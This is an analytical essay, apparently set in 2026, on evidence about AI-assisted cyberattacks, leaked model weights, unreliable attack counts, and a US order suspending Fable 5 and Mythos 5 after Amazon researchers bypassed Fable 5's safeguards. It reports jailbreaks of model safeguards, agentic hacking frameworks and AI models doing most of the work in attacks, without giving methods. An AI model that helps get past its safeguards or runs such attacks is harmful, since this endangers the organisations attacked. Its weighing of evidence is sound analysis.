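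In summer 2026 the argument from capability still had some force. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested, among other things, whether another Chinese model could turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models. The claim in the title of Uren's June article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), was therefore premature.

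This had changed by autumn. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for Firefox from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level "by all measures". This was a slight exaggeration, since Epoch's index put it five points lower. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public about five months later, in November.

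An attack is weaker evidence of a leak once public models are as good as the private one, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a private model's weights have leaked. While no public model is as good, an attack of a certain quality has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in a given month if the weights have leaked and a 1 per cent chance if they have not. Seeing such an attack raises the probability of a leak from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. Half a year later, when anyone can download a model that good, the chances might be 60 and 40 per cent, and the same attack would raise the probability from 0.1 to only 0.15 per cent.

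Investigators may examine an attack months after it happened, but they should compare it with the models that were public at the time. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn does not help explain an attack in May 2026 that seemed to need Mythos. The same reasoning applies to each new closed model. An attack in December 2026 that was clearly beyond Kimi K3.1 Pro would again narrow the possible sources, but these would still include people, other private models and authorised users.

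### Has any attack been tied to leaked weights?

No one appears to have publicly shown that an attack used leaked weights. The human attackers in the cases above used ordinary accounts, resellers, stolen keys or open-weight models. No public evidence links the Numbat files to an attack.

A successful attack with stolen weights could leave no evidence for the maker to find, so the lack of known cases does not prove that none has happened. But attackers have little reason to use stolen weights. They would have to steal several terabytes from a well-defended company, or buy them from someone who had, and then pay for the machines to run them. Resold access to a closed model is cheaper, and an open-weight model that is a few months behind is free to download. A state that had large computing resources and wanted to avoid the maker's logs would have the strongest motive, but it would also be the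 least likely to leave the files where investigators could find them.

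## How many attacks have used AI?

Investigators have shown that attackers used AI models in many attacks, though no public case ties an attack to leaked weights. These cases aren't enough to work out how common AI-assisted attacks are, because nobody seems to publish both the number of attacks that used AI and the total number of attacks in the same set.

### Why the known cases don't make a rate

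There is no agreed rule about what to count. A study that includes attackers who only used a chatbot to correct a phishing email will get a much higher number than one that counts only break-ins run by AI agents. It is also unclear what counts as a single attack. A database could record the October 2026 sabotage of refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets as one campaign or as about 700 incidents.

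Many countries require companies to report data breaches. Companies generally have to say what the attackers took and whom it affects, but not whether the attackers used AI. Most victims couldn't tell anyway. Harrow Freight, the invented company, has a neat script and 4,000 fast commands as evidence, so it should answer "don't know". If the form offered only "yes" and "no", its answer would depend on who filled it in.

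Some kinds of AI use are easier to notice than others. An agent that tries every possible way in leaves thousands of log entries, while a script written by a chatbot can look just like one written by a person. Security companies see mainly their own clients, and AI companies see only their own services. Automatic detectors can't reliably find the cases these companies miss because they make too many mistakes on unfamiliar code.

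People who report or count AI attacks often have an interest in the result. Sellers of AI defences and embarrassed victims may prefer a high number, while an AI company would rather have a low number for its own models. Many victims also never report the attack, especially if they have paid a ransom, so every count misses some.

### The 80 per cent figure

In April 2025, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Sloan business school and two employees of the security company Safe Security released a widely criticised working paper that tried to estimate the share of attacks involving AI. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

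The main problem is the definition of an AI-driven attack. Siegel and colleagues decided which criminal groups used AI and then counted every attack by those groups, without checking whether each attack had used it. LockBit alone contributed 815 attacks, all of which would have counted even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

The evidence about the groups was also weak. For four groups, Siegel and colleagues cited general advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Akira, they cited a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", the year after the attacks they were counting. They cited a more relevant source for FunkSec, a Check Point report on "AI-powered ransomware", but FunkSec accounted for only 74 of the 2,272 attacks.

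They also used the term "AI" very loosely. They called WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered attacks, although both spread in 2017 using fixed code. They wrote that LockBit's software used AI models to choose when to attack, often at night or on weekends, but a simple timer could do that.

The total of 2,811 is misleading too. Siegel and colleagues called it the total number of recorded ransomware events, but it exactly equals the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups in one of their later tables. They counted eight of those groups as AI-enabled, all but Play and Medusa. The 80.83 per cent is therefore the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks, and it leaves out attacks by anyone else. If other groups had carried out another 2,811 attacks without AI, the share would have been about 40 per cent, even if every other decision in the paper had been right.

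The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The detailed text attributed the attacks to groups that used AI, but the summary stated that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) stated that AI had "powered" 80.83 per cent of the attacks and that criminals were using agents to run whole ransomware campaigns.

Security researchers who track these groups then criticised the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense with no proof. He objected that the CISA advisories did not mention AI. He also complained that the paper did not disclose that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on Safe Security's advisory board, though the paper's title page named the two authors who worked for the company. Marcus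 Hutchins, known for stopping WannaCry, wrote that the definition covered any group that used AI for anything.

MIT removed the paper from its website and announced that a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The paper gives no usable estimate of how many ransomware attacks used AI in 2024, but its withdrawal does not mean that few ransomware groups used it.

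### What rose in October 2026

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. This is probably the best of the autumn's figures, because one official body counted the same kind of report in both periods.

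But the figure counts breach reports, so it doesn't show how many attacks used AI. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is inferred from the timing and scale of the rise. One break-in at a shared supplier could have led dozens of its customers to file reports. Companies may also have checked their systems after hearing about other attacks and found older break-ins. A single group with one good exploit could have caused much of the rise, with or without an AI model. The PHP flaws that led European governments to take websites offline became public on 21 October, too late to explain the rise.

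Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about the same month (full story in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Most reported large increases, many of them between 30 and 100 per cent, but they were not all counting the same thing.

| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
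| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | Average for 2026 | More than doubled |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 72% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41%; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 27% |
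| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

Counts of calls and requests for help can exaggerate a rise in attacks. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. Those victims presumably called other firms, so one break-in could have produced several requests. A firm's caseload also grows when it gains clients, even if each client is no more likely to be attacked.

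Still, so many firms reported increases that a real rise is very likely. Whether AI caused it is less clear, because the survey measured how busy the firms were, not how many of their cases involved a model. Experts told Reuters that freely available AI agents had made hackers much more effective. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of that explanation and described "a year-long climb in volume". Rapid7's figures could be explained by AI tools that mostly add small break-ins, but also by a new batch of stolen passwords.

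On 1 December, Kobie (2026) reported on the survey in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*. Kobie wrote in the opening sentence that breaches had "doubled" because of AI, although doubling was the top of the survey's range of 30 to 100 per cent.

### Britain's "marked rise"

On 24 November, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they called it "a marked rise" and blamed "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let a model operate hacking tools and were originally made for authorised security testers. The officials named ARTEX as the most prominent and listed five others.

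This is better evidence of AI's role than a rise in the total number of attacks, because such a framework can leave recognisable traces in a victim's logs. But neither Martin nor CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quoted a number from the post, so readers can't tell how large the rise was or how many attacks there were before it.

The September start date is also a little puzzling. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in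 September.

One explanation is that reports took weeks to reach the agency. Another is that attackers were changing their tools without attacking much more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 550 of the 1,000 attacks in one month use AI. Chatbots help with 500 of them, and investigators notice the AI in 4 per cent of those. Agents run the other 50, and investigators notice the AI in 80 per cent of those. They therefore record 60 AI-assisted attacks. Two months later, some attackers have switched to agents, so chatbots help with 400 attacks and agents run 150. Investigators now record 136, more than twice as many, although the number of attacks and the number that used AI have not changed.

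The NCSC officials described the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier. If that happens, the number of recorded AI attacks could fall while the real number rises.

The officials also said attackers were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A count based on AI companies' logs would miss most of these attacks. For example, Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts could not have included attackers who ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines.

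Even a perfect count of AI use would not show how many attacks had depended on it. The officials wrote that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost.

CrowdStrike's Eric Loui told CyberScoop that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegated decisions to AI agents. That is a count of groups, not attacks, and counting all of their attacks as AI attacks would repeat Siegel and colleagues' mistake.

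### The FBI's warning

On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The notice used the abbreviation "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order had told agencies to use that term instead of AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Readers could easily think the attackers had something far more advanced than ordinary models.

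The FBI did not name the agencies under attack or the people responsible, and Skinner reported no arrests or charges. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, adds that the notice gave no count of incidents. The FBI therefore reported that such attacks were happening and gave a start date, but did not measure a rise. That date does not mark the start of AI-assisted attacks, since the FBI's alert of 13 November had traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August.

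Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reported that the FBI had published 102 internet addresses and technical fingerprints of ARTEX, which makes the warning easier to check than a bare statement. The number of addresses doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one attacker can use many addresses and attack many victims from each.

The Hacker News reported, from a search of public records of the web, that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after GitHub removed the program on 8 October. This is good evidence that ARTEX spread quickly, but the count is a poor measure of how many people used it in attacks, because researchers and authorised testers run it too.

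Press accounts differed on how much the AI did. Faisal (2026), in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*, wrote that the attacks ran "almost entirely on autopilot", while ThreatRoundup stressed that people still chose the targets and supervised. Both descriptions could fit the same attack, so researchers would have to decide in advance how to classify it.

The warning also followed weeks of outages at Microsoft and US federal agencies, which some readers may have counted as AI attacks. Skinner noted that officials had attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. CyberScoop reported that some of the outages seemed to result partly from hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. If so, AI contributed to those outages through defensive work rather than attacks.

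### What a sound count would need

A sound count would first have to distinguish attacks that a model ran from attacks in which it only helped. It would then need a sample chosen without knowing whether AI was involved, such as every tenth breach report to a regulator. Collections of "AI attacks" can't serve as the sample because they leave out the attacks in which nobody suspected AI.

Next, the researchers would need a coding rule, meaning written instructions for classifying each case. Two people should apply it separately and publish how often they disagreed. A simple rule might look like this.

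| Category | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| A model ran the attack | A transcript, or traces of an agent framework, that match the victim's logs |
| A model helped | A recovered prompt and answer, or malware that contains its own request to a model |
| No model took part | A nearly complete record of the attackers' work with no sign of AI |
| Can't tell | Anything else, including code that only looks AI-written |

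Harrow's case would go in the last category, and so would many real ones. Suppose Japan's regulator checked a random 200 of its 830 reports and found that 20 of the attacks had used AI, 50 had not, and 130 were impossible to classify. The true share in the sample could then be anywhere from 10 to 75 per cent. Chance variation in which reports were drawn would add only a few percentage points at either end, so better evidence about each case would narrow the range far more than a larger sample would.

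Finally, the researchers should publish the evidence, or at least an anonymized list of cases with the reason for each decision. Outsiders could see that the 2,811 attacks came from only ten groups because Siegel and colleagues published each group's total.

No public database or official scheme appears to meet these conditions. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the press, so it has no record of ordinary attacks for comparison. Unit 42's malware study did not compare the 12 AI-related samples from customers' computers with all the malware on those computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separated confirmed from potential AI involvement, a useful start on a rule for classifying attacks, but it applied the distinction to trends, not to a sample of attacks.

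CISA may be in the best position to provide a better figure. Skinner reported that the agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators. CISA presumably knows how many of these attacks it responded to and how many incidents it handled in total. If it published both numbers and its rule for deciding which attacks involved AI, they would give an official rate, though only for the kinds of organisation that ask CISA for help.

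## What happens when governments act on unverified claims?

Governments sometimes act on claims about AI and hacking before anyone has finished checking them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. One reason was a technical finding whose importance Anthropic disputed. Another was reportedly a suspicion that a group linked to China had used one of the models. Anthropic later partly confirmed the finding, but nobody has produced public evidence for the suspicion.

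### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against dangerous hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to let selected organisations find and fix software flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
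| Early June | At the White House's request, Anthropic cancels a South Korean telecoms company's access to Mythos |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warns officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 13 June | Semafor reports the suspicion about China |
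| 26 June | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known time the US had used export controls to restrict a particular AI model on national security grounds.

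Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The article also cited a Politico report of several calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials before the order. The 90 minutes may have run from the arrival of the letter. The calls are harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic had heard nothing, unless officials had not described the problem as a national security threat. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) later repeated the 90-minute figure as fact.

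### What Amazon found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Officials had described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company described the results as a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

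Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

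If that is right, Amazon's results were almost no evidence that the bypass had released Mythos's special abilities, because a much weaker model would have produced the same results. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had billions of dollars at stake, and did not publish the prompts. The prompts matter because models find a flaw much more easily when they are pointed to the right code, as AISLE's tests of small models showed. Amazon's report does not appear to be public either.

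Even a harmless result shows that the safeguards have a gap, and the comparison doesn't settle whether someone else might have used that gap, or another one, to get something worse. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method had reached only into this margin. Before the release, Anthropic, government testers and outside companies had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. That is good evidence that a serious bypass was hard to find, although Amazon found a minor one within two days of the release.

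Amazon's stake in Anthropic also gives its warning some weight. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter came from that stake, so it had a strong reason not to cause trouble for the company. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, which makes its interests less clear. Nolan noted that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for its opinion.

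### The administration's account

David Sacks, a Trump technology adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest account from the government's side in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware described in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic found the bypass, and officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He argued that Anthropic could hardly dismiss a bypass of the safeguards on something it had itself wanted regulated as a cyberweapon.

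There is a reasonable argument that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards would expose more than one in GPT-5.5's, even though GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Fable 5's safeguards were what separated the public from Mythos, which Anthropic had said for two months was too dangerous to release widely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

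Sacks's account was second-hand, however. The post began by saying that it was based on conversations with people inside and outside government and described what Sacks believed to be true. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a similar version that an unnamed senior official gave Politico, in which the controls were "a last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. Anthropic has confirmed that it disagreed about the seriousness of the bypass. It has not said that it refused to fix the bypass, and it had fixed it by 30 June.

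Some critics suspected a different motive for the June order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the two. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, made that denial a little less convincing by publicly linking them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that he compared the order with the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic, which he called "the right move". Hegseth did not issue the order, so his remarks are weak evidence of the motives of the officials who did.

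### Who was the China-linked group?

The suspicion about China became public on 13 June, when Semafor published *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The article cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted "partly" because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which group this was, how it had got access and how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access during the talks about the bypass and the export controls.

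The claim changed as others repeated it. Nolan wrote that, according to Semafor, the group was suspected of already using the bypass that Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article did not connect the group to that bypass. The Washington Examiner left out Albergotti's word "partly" and reported that the government had imposed the restrictions after suspicions arose about Mythos 5. Albergotti had written only "Mythos" and described it as the model launched in April.

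Two days later the Washington Post published an account that may explain the suspicion. According to the summary in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more but did not identify them for several days. The new list included a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cancelled the firm's access, but officials had lost confidence in Anthropic's ability to protect the technology.

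Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* found that its own business in China was tiny, with seven employees and revenue of about $1.9 million in 2024. It sold its stake of about 6.6 per cent in China Unicom, a state-owned operator, in 2009. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger interests in China, including in semiconductors. SK Telecom denied having any ties to China. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reported that South Korea's other two big operators also denied involvement. One said it had never applied for Mythos, although it uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

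If SK Telecom was the group in Semafor's report, the phrase "a China-linked group had accessed Mythos" described a customer to whom Anthropic had given access. There would have been no leak or break-in, and the dispute would be about whether the customer was trustworthy. No official has confirmed on the record that the two stories are about the same organisation, so Semafor's source may have meant a different one.

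FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 20 per cent chance that an entity with substantial links to China had obtained meaningful access to Mythos. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a link, and FutureSearch had no access to classified intelligence. It also considered whether Chinese hackers could have reached Mythos through SK Telecom, which had discovered a serious breach in 2025, but noted that SK Telecom had access to the model for only a few days.

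Provider logs could help answer this question. Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic may have records of what SK Telecom's accounts asked the model to do. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published anything about any such records.

### How the restriction ended

The Commerce Department's letter relied on a third claim. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would use or obtain the models. Because this claim is about what might happen, the department did not need to show that anyone had misused the models. The table compares the claims behind the order.

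| Claim | Who made it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| There was a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic confirmed it |
| It exposed dangerous abilities that other models lack | Sacks, by implication | Anthropic's tests found the opposite; no independent test |
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | Unnamed sources in the press | A partner with slight ties to China; no official evidence |
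| Foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | Lutnick's letter | No reasoning |

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the work had produced significant progress, and he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later the department lifted all the controls. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks.

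The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable 5 and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic wrote that the classifier stopped Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It addressed the bypass, but would have done nothing about a partner with ties to China or a copy of the model in foreign hands. Either officials cared mainly about the bypass, or Anthropic's promises and private explanations had satisfied them about the other risks. Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended, which suggests that some concern about partners remained.

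Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted a Commerce statement about the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies the risks had fallen. That could be true, but the statement could also describe a decision officials had come to regret.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter that Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical tests behind it and the standard of evidence, and asked whether other public models had the same abilities. They offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting.

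At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not reviewed the order because the law did not require a review for this kind of letter. Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

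That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might have thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high, or it might have tested the old safeguards only after the order. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking what standards the administration used, in a letter included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

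### What it cost

Users lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and companies that had built it into their software had to switch models without notice. Defenders who used the models to find flaws lost them too. In an open letter, about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Many signatories probably used those tools, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also had the expertise to judge the claim.

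The larger harm may be to trust in American AI. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who said that customers "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries needed AI that a foreign government could not turn off. The senators wrote that a Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order, though other news may have contributed. Nobody has published a total cost, and Anthropic still sold shares to the public in November.

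The order may also have changed how companies behave. The senators noted that OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary system for sharing new models with the government before release. That may encourage companies to cooperate, but Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI labs less open with the government. A company that expects a minor test result to take its product off the market has a reason not to share it.

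### Congress and the GTG-1002 report

Seven months earlier, lawmakers had reacted to another claim they could not check. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on X that AI would destroy us unless regulating it immediately became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted rules that suited them were manipulating Murphy and using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

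Both went well beyond the evidence. Anthropic had not published its transcripts or its reasons for blaming China. But LeCun offered no evidence that the campaign was invented, and the report was a poor argument for restricting open-weight models because Claude is not one.

The House Homeland Security Committee took a more useful step. Its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked Amodei to testify in December about the campaign and invited executives from Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, a security company. Garbarino described the case as a foreign adversary using commercial AI to carry out nearly an entire operation, which repeated Anthropic's account but left out its reservations about Claude's mistakes. Still, calling a witness takes little effort, harms nobody if the claim turns out to be wrong, and lets lawmakers ask for the missing evidence.

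Chairman Garbarino was similarly careful about the June order. He supported the administration's decision to treat AI hacking abilities as a national security issue but warned against measures that hurt American companies and defenders, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

### Which models do attackers use?

Claims about attackers' tools also matter in the dispute over open-weight models. Developers cannot monitor or withdraw these models, so some people want governments to restrict their release. Opponents argue that attackers would find other tools and that defenders need the models.

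In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) opposed restricting either kind of model. Saxe argued, in part, that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies that run them watch for misuse and block it. If so, restricting models like Fable 5 mostly affects honest users.

The cases from 2026 give this claim mixed support. The BOSSAI operator in Taiwan turned to models on local machines when commercial ones refused to hack. But the Chinese-speaking group that compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia mainly used Claude, which it reached through a proxy service. Talos found that the hackers whose records it studied mostly used closed models, though these were probably overrepresented in its sample. Britain's NCSC named both open models and illegal resellers. Monitoring therefore deters some attackers, while others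 hide behind resold accounts.

None of this shows what the attackers would have done without a particular model. Anyone who wants to restrict either kind of model needs that evidence, but almost nobody has it.

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos, had been public for over a month without much visible harm.

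A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed within weeks. Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October and listed people who had predicted worse, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. A month without a disaster was weak evidence for his argument, because attackers need time to adopt a new model and victims need time to notice attacks. Nobody has shown how much of the October wave came from open-weight models, so it is also weak evidence against his argument.

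Lambert also complained that exaggerated warnings had persuaded the federal government that Mythos was a cyberweapon. Sacks described Mythos in almost the same way in June when he defended the order against Anthropic. When a company or commentator makes a claim to encourage caution, a government can later use it as a reason to act against a model.

Both sides also use the estimate that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of restrictions take it to mean that dangerous abilities will soon be available to everyone. The experts who signed the June letter used it to argue that withdrawing American models would hurt defenders while their adversaries kept advancing. The estimate is well supported, but choosing between these policies also requires some idea of how much damage the models would do.

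Governments also have less control over open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain. Tech Policy Press pointed out that these models had so far escaped export restrictions. The US government's June restriction therefore applied to a model that its maker could monitor, while anyone could still download Chinese models that, if Anthropic's tests were right, could find the same flaws.

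### Acting early or checking first

There are good reasons to act before the evidence is public. An intelligence agency that explained how it knew about a China-linked group might lose its source inside that group. Harm can also happen quickly, since a model can find a flaw and write the attack within hours. And if someone copies a model's weights, no later order can get them back. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless made the legal version of this argument, which is that if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

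One reason to check a claim before acting on it is that the action harms users even if the claim is false. An order can also set a precedent that lasts after the order ends. The legality of the June order is also in doubt, because export rules cover the release of technology, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that using a hosted model probably does not release it. If a rumour is enough to take a model off the market, competitors and hostile governments have a reason to start rumours. Unsupported stories about a reseller in China selling an unreleased Mythos model were already circulating in June, though nobody has shown that they influenced the order.

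A simple calculation shows which facts matter most. While a check is under way, an immediate ban is worth its cost if

p × h × s > c

where p is the chance that the claim is true, h is the daily harm if it is true, s is the share of that harm the ban would prevent, and c is the ban's daily cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban costs $20 million a day and that the harm would be $1 billion a day. If the ban would prevent all of it, a 2 per cent chance that the claim is true is enough to justify acting. If attackers could switch to other models and the ban would prevent only 5 per cent of the harm, the claim would need to be at least 40 per cent likely.

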